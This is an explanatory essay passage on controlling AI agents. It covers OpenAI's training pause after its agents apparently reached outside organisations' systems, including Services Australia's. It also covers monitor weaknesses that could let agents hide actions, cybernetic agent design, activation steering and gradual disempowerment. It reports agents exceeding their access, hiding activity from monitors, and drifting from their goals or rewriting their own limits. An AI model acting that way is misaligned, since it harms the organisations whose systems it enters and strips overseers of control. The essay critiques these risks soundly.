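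OpenAI said it had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not exclude a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that its monitors would detect too late. Two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its working products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

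OpenAI stopped training in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face and three months after the Medicare access, so the pause could not undo what agents had already done. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, and its search was still going on. It reported no evidence that the agent in Australia had reached the records of individual patients. That is reassuring if true, but it comes from the company's own review, and the Australian government has been carrying out another.

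A pause in training also does not shorten the time between discovering a breach and reporting it. The September pause lasted 11 days, while OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after recording the breach. Software fixes could shorten the 55 days in which nobody knew about the breach, but the 29-day delay depended on OpenAI's judgment about when to tell the agency.

OpenAI also decided when each pause should begin and what would be good enough to end it. It expects to need more pauses as the technology develops. That is responsible, but the organisations whose computers the agents ended up on still have no power to call a pause themselves. If Services Australia had wanted OpenAI to stop in July, it would have had to discover the breach and then persuade the company.

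### Old laws for new agents

Some engineers think cybernetics can make agents more dependable. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that people now build agents by trial and error and that the field needs a science. They turn six ideas from cybernetics into design principles: feedback, requisite variety, stability, the black box, the observer inside the loop, and the limit on how much information a channel can carry.

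Wang and colleagues identify a real fault in language models, which they call feedback blindness. An agent may run a program, receive an error message, and then repeat its earlier plan as if it had never received the message. They recommend software around the model that makes it acknowledge each result before it plans the next action. Wiener's lock master likewise had to look at the indicator for it to be of any use.

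Agents are also prone to goal drift. As an agent works, its record of the task fills up with intermediate results and error messages, and the original instructions have less and less influence on what it does. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a company's website load faster without removing anything. Four hundred steps later, the agent may be deleting photographs because each deletion improves the loading time. Wang and colleagues suggest an inner loop that regularly gives the model the original instructions again. If the agent keeps missing its goal, a slower outer loop revises the goal, divides it into smaller ones or asks a person.

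Wang and colleagues take the two loops from Ashby's homeostat, where the outer loop changed the machine's settings but left the limits where Ashby had put them. In their version, the outer loop changes the limits. An agent that can't speed up the website without deleting photographs might therefore decide that deleting them is acceptable. Asking a person is one of the options they list, but it would be much safer to make it the only one whenever the goal itself is in question. If an agent can change its own instructions, the people who gave them may lose the protection those instructions provided.

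Two of the other principles also need care outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues interpret requisite variety as a reason to give agents a wide range of actions. But an operator may have to notice and correct each new action an agent can take, so a more capable agent needs a more capable supervisor. They also advise agents to treat an unfamiliar system as a black box and learn about it through small, easy probes. This is good practice on an engineer's own test machine, but a government may not welcome such probes on its website, even if they take the agent little effort.

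Wiener wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* to protest against treating people as components. Wang and colleagues introduce it as an argument about making components work together reliably, which Wiener also cared about. Their adaptation of his title replaces both references to humans with agents. Their design principles similarly cover how an agent should reach its goal in detail, with little about the people whose websites it visits on the way.

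### Steering a model from the inside

Engineers can also steer a language model almost literally. As the model works out each next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. Someone who wants more polite replies can record the activations for many polite texts and many rude ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *v*. While the model is writing, a program then adds some amount of this direction to the activations:

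new activations = old activations + strength × *v*

The intervention leaves the model itself unchanged, and setting its strength to zero restores the model's usual behaviour. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) groups interventions of this kind with two other ways of steering a model, choosing its input more carefully and editing its parameters.

When the amount of *v* added is fixed, the model follows a setting chosen in advance, like the figures on Wiener's music box. There is feedback only when something measures the result and uses the measurement to set the next strength. Suppose an operator wants replies that score 6 for politeness. With calm customers, the model scores 2 plus the strength, so the operator sets the strength at 4. With an angry customer, the model scores only the strength itself, so a fixed setting leaves the score at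 4 for the whole conversation. A program that measures each reply and raises the strength by half of any shortfall gives scores of 4, 5, 5.5 and 5.75. The error halves each time, as it did for the helmsman who corrected half his error.

This loop controls the tone of the conversation very well, but the customer may be angry because the company charged him twice. His anger enters the loop only as a disturbance that lowers the politeness score, and the program offsets it by becoming more polite while still refusing him.

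Companies more often use feedback earlier, while training a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give replies that the second would score highly. Nosrati and colleagues describe this as a control loop in which the language model is the system, the human judgments are the signal and the training method is the controller.

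The comparison is accurate, though it can overstate the power of the people who judge the replies. They correct the model, but the company usually decides what they should reward. The loop also stops when training ends. If a finished model misleads someone, that person's complaint changes the model only if the company collects it and trains the model again.

### When nobody needs to dominate

The incidents of 2026 had dates, so people could count the days before somebody noticed. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and others described a loss of control that might have no such date, which they called gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, the economy, culture and states could each drift away from what people want as AI takes over more of the work, until humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Ordinary incentives are enough to cause this,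 even if no AI system seizes power and nobody intends the result.

The argument relies on the fact that institutions have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Because these people can refuse to cooperate, even a selfish ruler has a reason to listen to them. In October 1972, for example, Chile's truck owners nearly stopped the economy by refusing to drive.

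Suppose a country had 40,000 truck drivers, and each year haulage firms replaced a tenth of those remaining with self-driving trucks. After ten years there would be about 14,000 drivers, and after twenty fewer than 5,000. Each firm would have a good reason to switch, because a competitor that switched first would charge less. A strike that could once have stopped the country would eventually delay only a few deliveries, though no firm had aimed to end strikes and no single year's replacements had seemed worth a protest.

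A pause like OpenAI's would do little here, because every truck follows its instructions and an engineer who inspected one would find no faults. Kulveit and others instead suggested measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of humans. Counting drivers is easy, but it is much harder to measure how far a government still depends on its citizens until they try to refuse it something.

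One good objection to the argument is that earlier machines also replaced workers, and people who left farms found work in factories, where they could strike again. The argument therefore depends on AI replacing most kinds of human work, which is a much stronger assumption than the replacement of drivers. Another good objection is that a population could have a smaller share of influence while living better than before. Kulveit and others distinguish this relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment. Chin and colleagues would count such people as having lost control if they could no longer choose their goals, but many people might accept less influence in return for shorter hours and better medicine.

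In a separate paper on AI takeover, Adam Bales distinguished three ways in which people could lose power. AI systems might dominate them, make them incapable of getting what they want, or settle humanity's future in their place. The self-driving trucks show how people could become incapable of getting what they want without AI systems dominating them. An absence of malice would be little comfort to the drivers. Under the definition that critics have applied to cybernetics, people are dominated if those in charge can ignore their response, and a government with self-driving trucks can ignore a drivers' strike even if it never wanted to.

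The drivers would still have their votes. They could elect a government that taxed the haulage firms and shared the money, and this might be worth more to them than the power to block a road. Their position would then depend on the government obeying election results even when it no longer needed the voters for anything else.
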